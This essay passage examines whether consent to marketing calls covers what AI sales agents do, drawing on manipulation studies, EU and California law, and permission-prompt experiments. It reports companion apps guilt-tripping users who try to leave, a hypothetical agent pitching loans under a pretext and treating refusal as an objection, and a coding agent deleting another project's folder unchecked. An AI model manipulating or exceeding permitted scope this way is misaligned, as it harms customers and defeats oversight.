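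The university's ethics committee had warned that the project was exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. Its advice was not binding. The university first told the moderators that the risks were minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

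The members had agreed, about as clearly as anyone can, to let others try to change their minds, so that can't have been the complaint. But they had agreed to argue with people who were telling the truth about themselves. Of the four dimensions of scope, the comments fitted the subject and, broadly, the manner. They went beyond the consent in their means, because a machine wrote them, and because the speakers they presented did not exist.

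By the same reasoning, consent to "marketing calls" covers an open attempt to sell Maria car insurance, but not an agent that pretends to be a mother too or asks about her debts as if it needed the answers for her quote.

### When the agent wins a yes

Suppose the agent asks Maria whether she would like to hear about a loan, and she says yes. Her answer is a new consent, so it could cover the loan pitch even if the box she ticked on the form did not. But the agent is meant to get her to say yes, and it has chosen what to tell her for the previous ten minutes, so it may have influenced her answer.

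A person's consent is still valid if the agent persuaded her with reasons. Otherwise, almost every successful sale would be invalid. On Bromwich and Millum's account, a lie about a deal-breaker would invalidate her consent. Pressure is harder to judge, particularly when it relies on ordinary politeness.

The clearest evidence comes from companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI model play the user and send 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so the behaviour is a product choice.

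In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those whose companion said it had one more thing to say before they left. Every manipulative reply tested kept people longer than the plain one. Curiosity and anger explained some of the difference, but enjoyment did not.

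De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three-quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely. One person who had already said they were leaving reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". These people were talking to a made-up companion in a paid study, and a customer may feel less obliged to an insurer. Still, the experiment weakens the defence that Maria stayed on the line, which companies might use against her, because people can stay in a conversation they are trying to end.

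One rough test of a customer's consent is whether she would still have agreed if she could have read the agent's instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot kept about half of its influence when people could read its instructions. The test isn't perfect, since people who learn that someone wants to persuade them may dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. But a company that expects its agent to fail the test has reason to doubt that its customers are really agreeing.

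What Maria agrees to also matters. If she agrees only to hear about a loan, she risks a few minutes and can change her mind, but if she agrees to borrow, she may be paying for years. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Maria's enthusiasm for the loan might fade just as much, but she would still owe the money.

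### The human salesperson

The best argument for the company is that human salespeople also adapt to the customer and try to persuade her. Few people think that a form has to set out in advance what a salesperson will say, or that a customer's consent lapses because the salesperson was persuasive. Anyone who wants a stricter rule for AI has to identify a relevant difference between an AI agent and a salesperson.

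An agent's power to persuade might weaken the consent because AI is more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI beat every group of people tested in written conversation. It moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. It was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with coached debaters.

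A voice agent can't talk much faster than a person without losing the listener, so much of this advantage may disappear on the phone. The study also did not test experienced salespeople. *Emotion vs. information*, by Jing, Xu and colleagues, reports a field experiment at a securities firm in which AI callers gained from giving information but lost from their lack of empathy. In 2025, Kaewtawee and colleagues thought their telesales agent matched people in the routine parts of a call but lagged in complex persuasion. Even if today's agents are better than any salesman, it isn't clear why that should affect consent, since a customer has consented to the same thing however skilled the salesman is.

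The number of people an agent can reach is a stronger reason for regulating agents than for doubting Maria's consent. An agent that nudges a million people into bad loans does far more harm than one pushy employee. But its calls to other people don't change what Maria agreed to or how freely she agreed.

The reply based on optimisation is stronger. In Tannenbaum's trial, a model trained on sales conversations turned 21.6% more of the visitors it talked to into customers than a leading general-purpose model did with the same interface, tools and instructions. This kind of training rewards whatever precedes a sale, whether or not it works by giving reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With the open models they had trained for ordinary conversation, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy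 by a similar amount.

Commission also rewards human sellers for closing sales, and some learn to mislead. But a salesman can recognise a trick and refuse to use it. A company that optimises an agent has to build in that restraint, as Tannenbaum did by training Javo not to make claims missing from the shop's catalogue. Maria therefore has a reason to ask what else the company trained the agent for, but the optimisation doesn't show that her consent failed.

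A hidden goal is a better objection. Most people know that a car salesman wants to sell them a car, and they discount what he says. The readers in the book experiment thought they were getting help to find a book, and most never noticed that they were being steered. Maria knows she is on a marketing call, so she should expect a pitch. She has less reason to expect that questions that sound like part of a car quote are meant to qualify her for a loan. It would be just as wrong for a human to ask them on the same pretext.

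The last difference is in social cues. A customer can often hear that a salesman is embarrassed, bored or too eager, and he may back off when he hears that she is upset. The people who said goodbye to a companion app were polite to it, but it did not respond politely. Politeness restrains both sides when the caller is human, but an agent will respect a customer's reluctance only if its developers have made it do so.

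The company is right that persuasion doesn't need special consent just because an AI is doing it. Concealment, false claims and pressure when Maria tries to leave take the agent outside her consent, as they would a person. With an AI agent, though, a company can add these methods to every call at once, or remove them.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

If Maria lived in the European Union, the company would also have to consider Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or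 be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Because the ban covers "aim or effect", a company can't escape it just by saying that it never meant its trained agent to manipulate anyone. But the threshold of significant harm excludes most of the conduct in this section. Choosing a sponsored e-book or spending another minute with a companion app does little harm. The Act's preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law.

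The loan could reach the threshold, since financial harm counts. A separate part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour and cause significant harm. The European Commission gives an example in its 2025 guidelines of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in desperate financial trouble. An agent that asked about Maria's debts and then used her distress to sell her a ruinous loan would look very similar. A loan at a fair rate would probably be lawful, even if the agent had used the baby to make her anxious.

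Article 5 has no general exception for people who agreed beforehand. The preamble mentions explicit consent only in connection with lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy. If an agent's methods met all the conditions of the ban, the company could not rely on the box Maria ticked, even if the form had described those methods clearly.

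## What should an agent do when the conversation goes beyond what was agreed?

Once the call begins, Maria's insurer can't improve its consent form, but its agent can still ask her what she wants to talk about. To ask at the right moment, the agent has to notice when the conversation goes beyond what she agreed to.

### Three tests for drift

Under Article 6(4) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collected personal data for one purpose may sometimes use it for another without asking again, if the two purposes are compatible. It has to consider how close the purposes are, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and whether it has safeguards such as encryption. The article doesn't protect an American customer of an American insurer, and it governs the use of data, not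 the subject of a conversation, but its factors are still useful here. Life insurance is fairly close to car insurance, and hearing about it would do Maria little harm. A loan is further from car insurance and could cost her a lot.

Helen Nissenbaum's test, contextual integrity, depends on the setting instead of the purpose. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that each social setting has its own norms about what information people pass on and to whom. Patients tell doctors about their bodies, and borrowers tell banks about their finances. Passing on information against a setting's norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. By this test, a lender Maria had approached could ask about her debts, but her car insurer could not.

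The simplest test is whether a reasonable person who filled in that form would expect to hear about the subject. US research rules on broad consent use a similar standard, as did the FCC's abandoned rule that calls must stay on topic. An insurer could measure this by showing its form to a few hundred people and asking which subjects they would expect to hear about.

| Turn in Maria's call | Compatible with the form's purpose? | Normal in this setting? | Would a reasonable customer expect it? |
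|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the car quote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It hears the baby and brings up life insurance | Life insurance perhaps, using the sound no | Offering another policy yes, using the sound no | A brief mention perhaps, but not because of her baby |
| It asks about income and debts | No | Not for a car insurer | No |
| It offers a loan | No | Not unless she had approached a lender | No |

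The tests mostly agree, though the questions about debts are less clear than they appear in the table. Car insurers in many US states use credit history to set prices, so Maria might reasonably assume the questions are for her quote. That makes it worse to ask them for another purpose without telling her.

Each test has a weakness that a company could exploit. The company applies the GDPR factors itself, and if it describes its purpose as "financial protection", almost anything it sells will look compatible. Reasonable expectations can fall as practices get worse. If every insurer starts asking about debts, customers will come to expect it without having agreed to it. Norms can shift in the same way, although Nissenbaum would also ask whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. Since asking Maria takes only a few seconds, the agent should treat a turn as drift if it fails *any*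 of the tests.

### Building a check into the agent

An agent can't apply these tests unless somebody has told it what the customer agreed to. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* says more generally that an organisation can't identify when an agent deviates from its limits unless those limits are explicit. For Maria's call, the limit could be as short as "car insurance quote only".

Software that screens an agent for harmful behaviour would probably miss most drift, because a loan offer is not harmful in itself. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, report a similar gap in agents that handle people's files and email. Their system, ConLeash, intercepts each action and describes it by the information's source, destination and sensitivity, and by what the action does. The action goes ahead if the user has already approved something at least as broad; otherwise, ConLeash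 asks the user.

The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which 291 actions went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent that uses a model to assess whether each action is risky, caught six. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project, and Auto mode approved this as an ordinary local operation. Li and colleagues note that Auto mode was designed for a different purpose, and they also labelled the sessions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Even so, the result shows that checking whether an action is dangerous is a poor way to tell whether anyone permitted it.

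Such a check is harder to build for speech, because a remark doesn't come with a file path or a recipient. But the AI-Salesman system already classifies the state of the conversation at every turn to choose its next sales tactic. A company could use the same kind of classifier to detect when the next remark is about a loan.

### Who changed the subject?

If Maria asks whether the company offers loans, the agent can tell her that it does and describe them briefly, but her question doesn't give it permission to go through her finances. If she only mentions that money is tight while explaining why she wants a cheap quote, she hasn't asked about loans.

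A company could exploit this distinction by having its agent ask, "How are you managing with the new baby?" and waiting for the customer to mention money. An agent trained on successful sales might learn to ask questions like this without anyone intending it. So a reviewer checking who changed the subject should also read what the agent said just before.

Researchers who conduct long interviews face a similar problem. A nurse who agreed to talk about her shifts may begin to describe her divorce, and an interviewer who wants rich material has a reason to let her continue. Many qualitative researchers therefore treat consent as ongoing throughout the interview, which they call process consent. The interviewer explains at the start that the nurse can skip any question. If she strays into something painful or private, the interviewer can ask whether she wants to go on and whether to keep recording.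 Interviewers don't ask at every digression, because that would make conversation impossible. Some also ask at the end whether she wants to take anything back, or they send her the transcript.

Maria's agent could easily copy that last step. Before hanging up, it could remind her that she mentioned her debts and ask whether she wants the company to delete that part. Deletion wouldn't undo the disclosure, particularly if an employee had already heard it, but it could keep anyone from using the information to sell her something or train the next agent.

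### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how much the customer could lose and whether she could undo the loss. Because Maria can't take back what she says about her debts, the agent needs her permission before it asks about them, even though the loan is the bigger decision.

Most drift is minor, and the agent should return to the subject. If a baby cries during a conversation about a quote, the agent can offer to wait and then carry on. Formally asking for consent would be absurd. Alberts (2024), in *Designing Social Actors*, argues that conversational systems need tact as well as good intentions, because too much friendliness can seem invasive and too much helpfulness patronising.

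Maria might well want to hear about life insurance, and hearing about it doesn't commit her to anything. The agent can finish the quote, then ask whether she wants to discuss life insurance.

The agent should keep a loan more separate from the current call, for example by sending her written details that name the lender and leaving her to get in touch. She could then compare offers without anyone on the line trying to persuade her. This is less convenient for her, but a loan that suits her today will probably still suit her tomorrow. If the company arranged another sales call instead, she would only face the same persuasion later.

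The agent should pass Maria to a human if she asks for one, or if she is confused or upset. This helps only if that person can do something about the problem. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, people who oversee an agent need the power and authority to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, and procedures to follow. An employee who sees only a note reading "interested in loan" doesn't know how the agent got her interested, and may not want to find out if they earn commission on loans.

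The agent should end the call when the quote is finished and Maria wants nothing else, or as soon as she asks it to stop. It should also end the call if it reaches someone who can't give permission. If her ten-year-old son answers, the agent can't get consent by asking him whether he minds a few questions about the family's money.

Sometimes the agent or a reviewer will notice only afterwards that the call went beyond Maria's quote. The company should then tell her, and it shouldn't use her answers about her debts unless she agrees. She can let the company keep those answers, but that doesn't mean she had permitted the questions when the agent asked them.

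### What makes fresh consent fair

Hine's *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* takes its model of consent from the sexual consent policies of American universities. Under these policies, people agree to a specific activity, so they have to agree again if the activity changes. Hine argues that companies using AI should treat consent as a continuing conversation, let users withdraw at any time and never badger them into saying yes. The comparison is too strong if it implies that every change of subject needs consent, since most conversation doesn't need it, but these conditions are sensible when consent is needed.

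The agent should use neutral wording when it raises a new subject. For example, it could say, "That's your car quote finished. We also sell life insurance. Would you like to hear about it, or shall we stop here?" This names the subject and makes it as easy to refuse as to accept. A question like "You'd want your little one to be looked after, wouldn't you?" is already a sales pitch, and a mother can't comfortably answer no.

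The agent also has to ask before it starts selling, or Maria will be saying yes partly because of persuasion she had not yet agreed to.

Maria must be able to refuse without penalty. Hine quotes the GDPR's statement that people don't consent freely if they can't refuse or withdraw "without detriment". The agent should therefore give Maria her quote before it asks about anything else, and keep the price the same if she declines. If it asks halfway through the quote, she may think that a lower price depends on her answer.

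An agent should drop a subject when the person refuses, but developers may have to design it to do so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit AI assistants, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. This is often useful in programming, but in a sales call the agent could treat "no, thanks" as an objection to overcome, and telesales playbooks contain tactics for doing that.

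The company should also record the agent's question and the conversation leading up to it. If it logs only "loan consent: yes", nobody can check whether the agent asked a leading question. People are often polite to an agent that is pressing them, so a reluctant "I suppose so" should count as a no.

Finally, Maria should be able to withdraw in ordinary speech, for instance by saying "I'd rather not talk about this", even if the company says there is only one way to opt out of future calls.

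### When leaving the subject is a duty

Suppose the agent asks about Maria's debts and she says her family would be better off without her. She agreed only to discuss car insurance, but it would be terrible to go back to the quote. The agent should ask her plainly whether she is thinking of harming herself, give her the number of a crisis line and bring a person onto the call if it can. It doesn't need fresh consent for any of this, for much the same reason that a surgeon doesn't need it in an emergency.

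This exception, like the surgeon's, covers only what protects her. The agent may not return to discussing life insurance once she sounds calmer, and the insurer should not use what she said to decide whether to insure her.

The agent may also mistake a figure of speech for a warning, as when a customer complains that her premiums are killing her. She doesn't need a crisis line, but asking whether she is all right would at worst be awkward, while missing a real warning could lead to a death. The same reasoning applies to other dangers. If Maria mentions that her brakes have stopped working properly, the agent should tell her not to drive the car, even though she asked only for a price.

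Hine extends this duty to harm that comes from the service itself. People who agree to an activity accept the consequences they could reasonably foresee, so anyone who discovers worse ones has to tell them. On this view, if the agent's own figures show that Maria couldn't afford the repayments, it has to tell her, even if she has agreed to hear about the loan.

### Does asking only produce reflex approval?

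If Maria's agent asked permission at every turn, she might start saying yes automatically, as research participants might when they receive too many requests.

There is good evidence from people who use AI agents for their own work that asking for approval can fail to get informed consent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the way users review actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without review, often because the user had switched off prompts that could run into the hundreds in one session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the user was approving. For example, someone who approves a short command to run a set-up script also approves whatever code is inside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or pressure to finish, so a series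 of approvals is poor evidence that they want the agent to stop asking.

When Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 16 people, only three said they normally read permission prompts carefully, and thirteen said they had chosen "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. Each participant did some tasks with ConLeash and others with ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts offered permission for a whole tool, such as the email program, while ConLeash offered narrower choices, such as searching only one folder. Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash reused these permissions to let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without another prompt, and it still prompted participants when an action went outside the limits.

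Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. That is encouraging, but the researchers recruited this small group through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of them used AI agents every day. ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each action, so it can prompt the user unnecessarily or miss something.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance to a trip or reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model decided when to ask for approval. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending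 money, sending messages, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided when the agent would ask | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since it asked every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The users, by writing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved about 67% of the unrequested actions. People who had to decide on every action approved 40%. All three groups felt about equally in control.

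Simple fatigue can't explain this, because the group that approved most saw fewer prompts than the group that approved least. Rule-writers who had chosen "never" for private information blocked those actions automatically, so their group's approval rate left out the most cautious answers, which may explain part of the gap. The difference from the AI-model group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The day was also imaginary, and Yan added people to the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. People sometimes want an action they didn't request, and some participants may have been glad of the travel insurance.

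In these experiments, the agent acts for the person who answers the prompt. Someone who approves an extra step by her own assistant usually wants it to finish her errand. Maria's agent, however, works for a company that writes the question and profits when she says yes, though she would face only one or two questions.

An agent should rarely ask for permission, and should not rely on asking to protect people. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unrequested look at it without stopping anything the task required, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". An insurer can make the stricter choice itself by barring its agent from selling loans on car insurance calls, and can have the agent ask only about subjects that customers might welcome.

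One answer can also set the limits for the rest of the call. Li and colleagues let participants state limits in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48. It failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". "Just the car, please" is clear enough that an agent that hears it shouldn't ask about anything else.

### What disclosure laws require

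Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires voice agents, like chatbots, to let people know that they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent on the phone should state at the start of the call that it is an AI. A distinctive tone is not enough, nor is calling itself an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions. The agent must also answer truthfully when someone asks. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

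One notice is usually enough, and the Commission warns that people stop noticing them when there are too many. But it thinks reminders will probably be needed where customers are more at risk of being misled, such as in insurance and financial advice. It particularly recommends a spoken reminder if the AI's role changes during a conversation. It also expects agents to disclose who they are acting for.

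If European rules covered Maria's call, the agent would have to make clear that it was now speaking for a lender, and it should probably remind her that it was an AI. That would help clarify who she was dealing with, but the agent could then start selling the loan without her permission, because Article 50 only requires it to give information.

Article 50 also requires a company that uses a system to infer people's emotions, for example from their voices, to tell the people exposed to it. But the company doesn't have to explain what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. So Maria could learn that the insurer's software was analysing her mood without learning that the insurer was using it to choose a good moment to mention life insurance.

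California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover Maria's agent.

A newer law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, will apply from 1 July 2027 to companion chatbots that children can use. Gonzalez (2026) explains in *California Opens the Courthouse Door* that operators will need crisis protocols, parental controls and periodic reminders that the child is talking to an AI. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence or discouraging a child from seeking help. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional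 distress". Unlike most of the telephone rules, these duties cover what happens during a conversation, but an adult who calls an insurer or answers its call gets no such protection.

### What AI developers require of their models

The company that built the underlying model may have its own rules. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) commits not to let anyone use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It also wants models acting on someone's behalf to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 18 August 2026, when it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

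According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. This is hard to apply to a sales agent, whose agenda comes from the business that deployed it. The models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. On Maria's call, the insurer is in the developer's position and she is the user, so the agent puts the insurer's instructions ahead of her wishes unless one of OpenAI's rules prevents it.

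Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models covers persuasion in more detail. Claude may influence what people believe through evidence and good arguments, and may appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the test of whether a customer would still have agreed after reading the agent's instructions. A business can restrict Claude to a narrow task, but it can't make Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or withhold basic safety information when a life is at risk.

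Anthropic's standards for a good professional also include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do. For Maria, much depends on whether the authorisation comes from her or the insurer. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent can respect its permissions and still exceed its task. A sales agent can also exceed a customer's permission while doing its assigned task. This happens if the insurer's instructions include loans and the agent offers Maria one, which she hasn't agreed to discuss. To prevent this, the insurer has to write the limits of her consent into the instructions.
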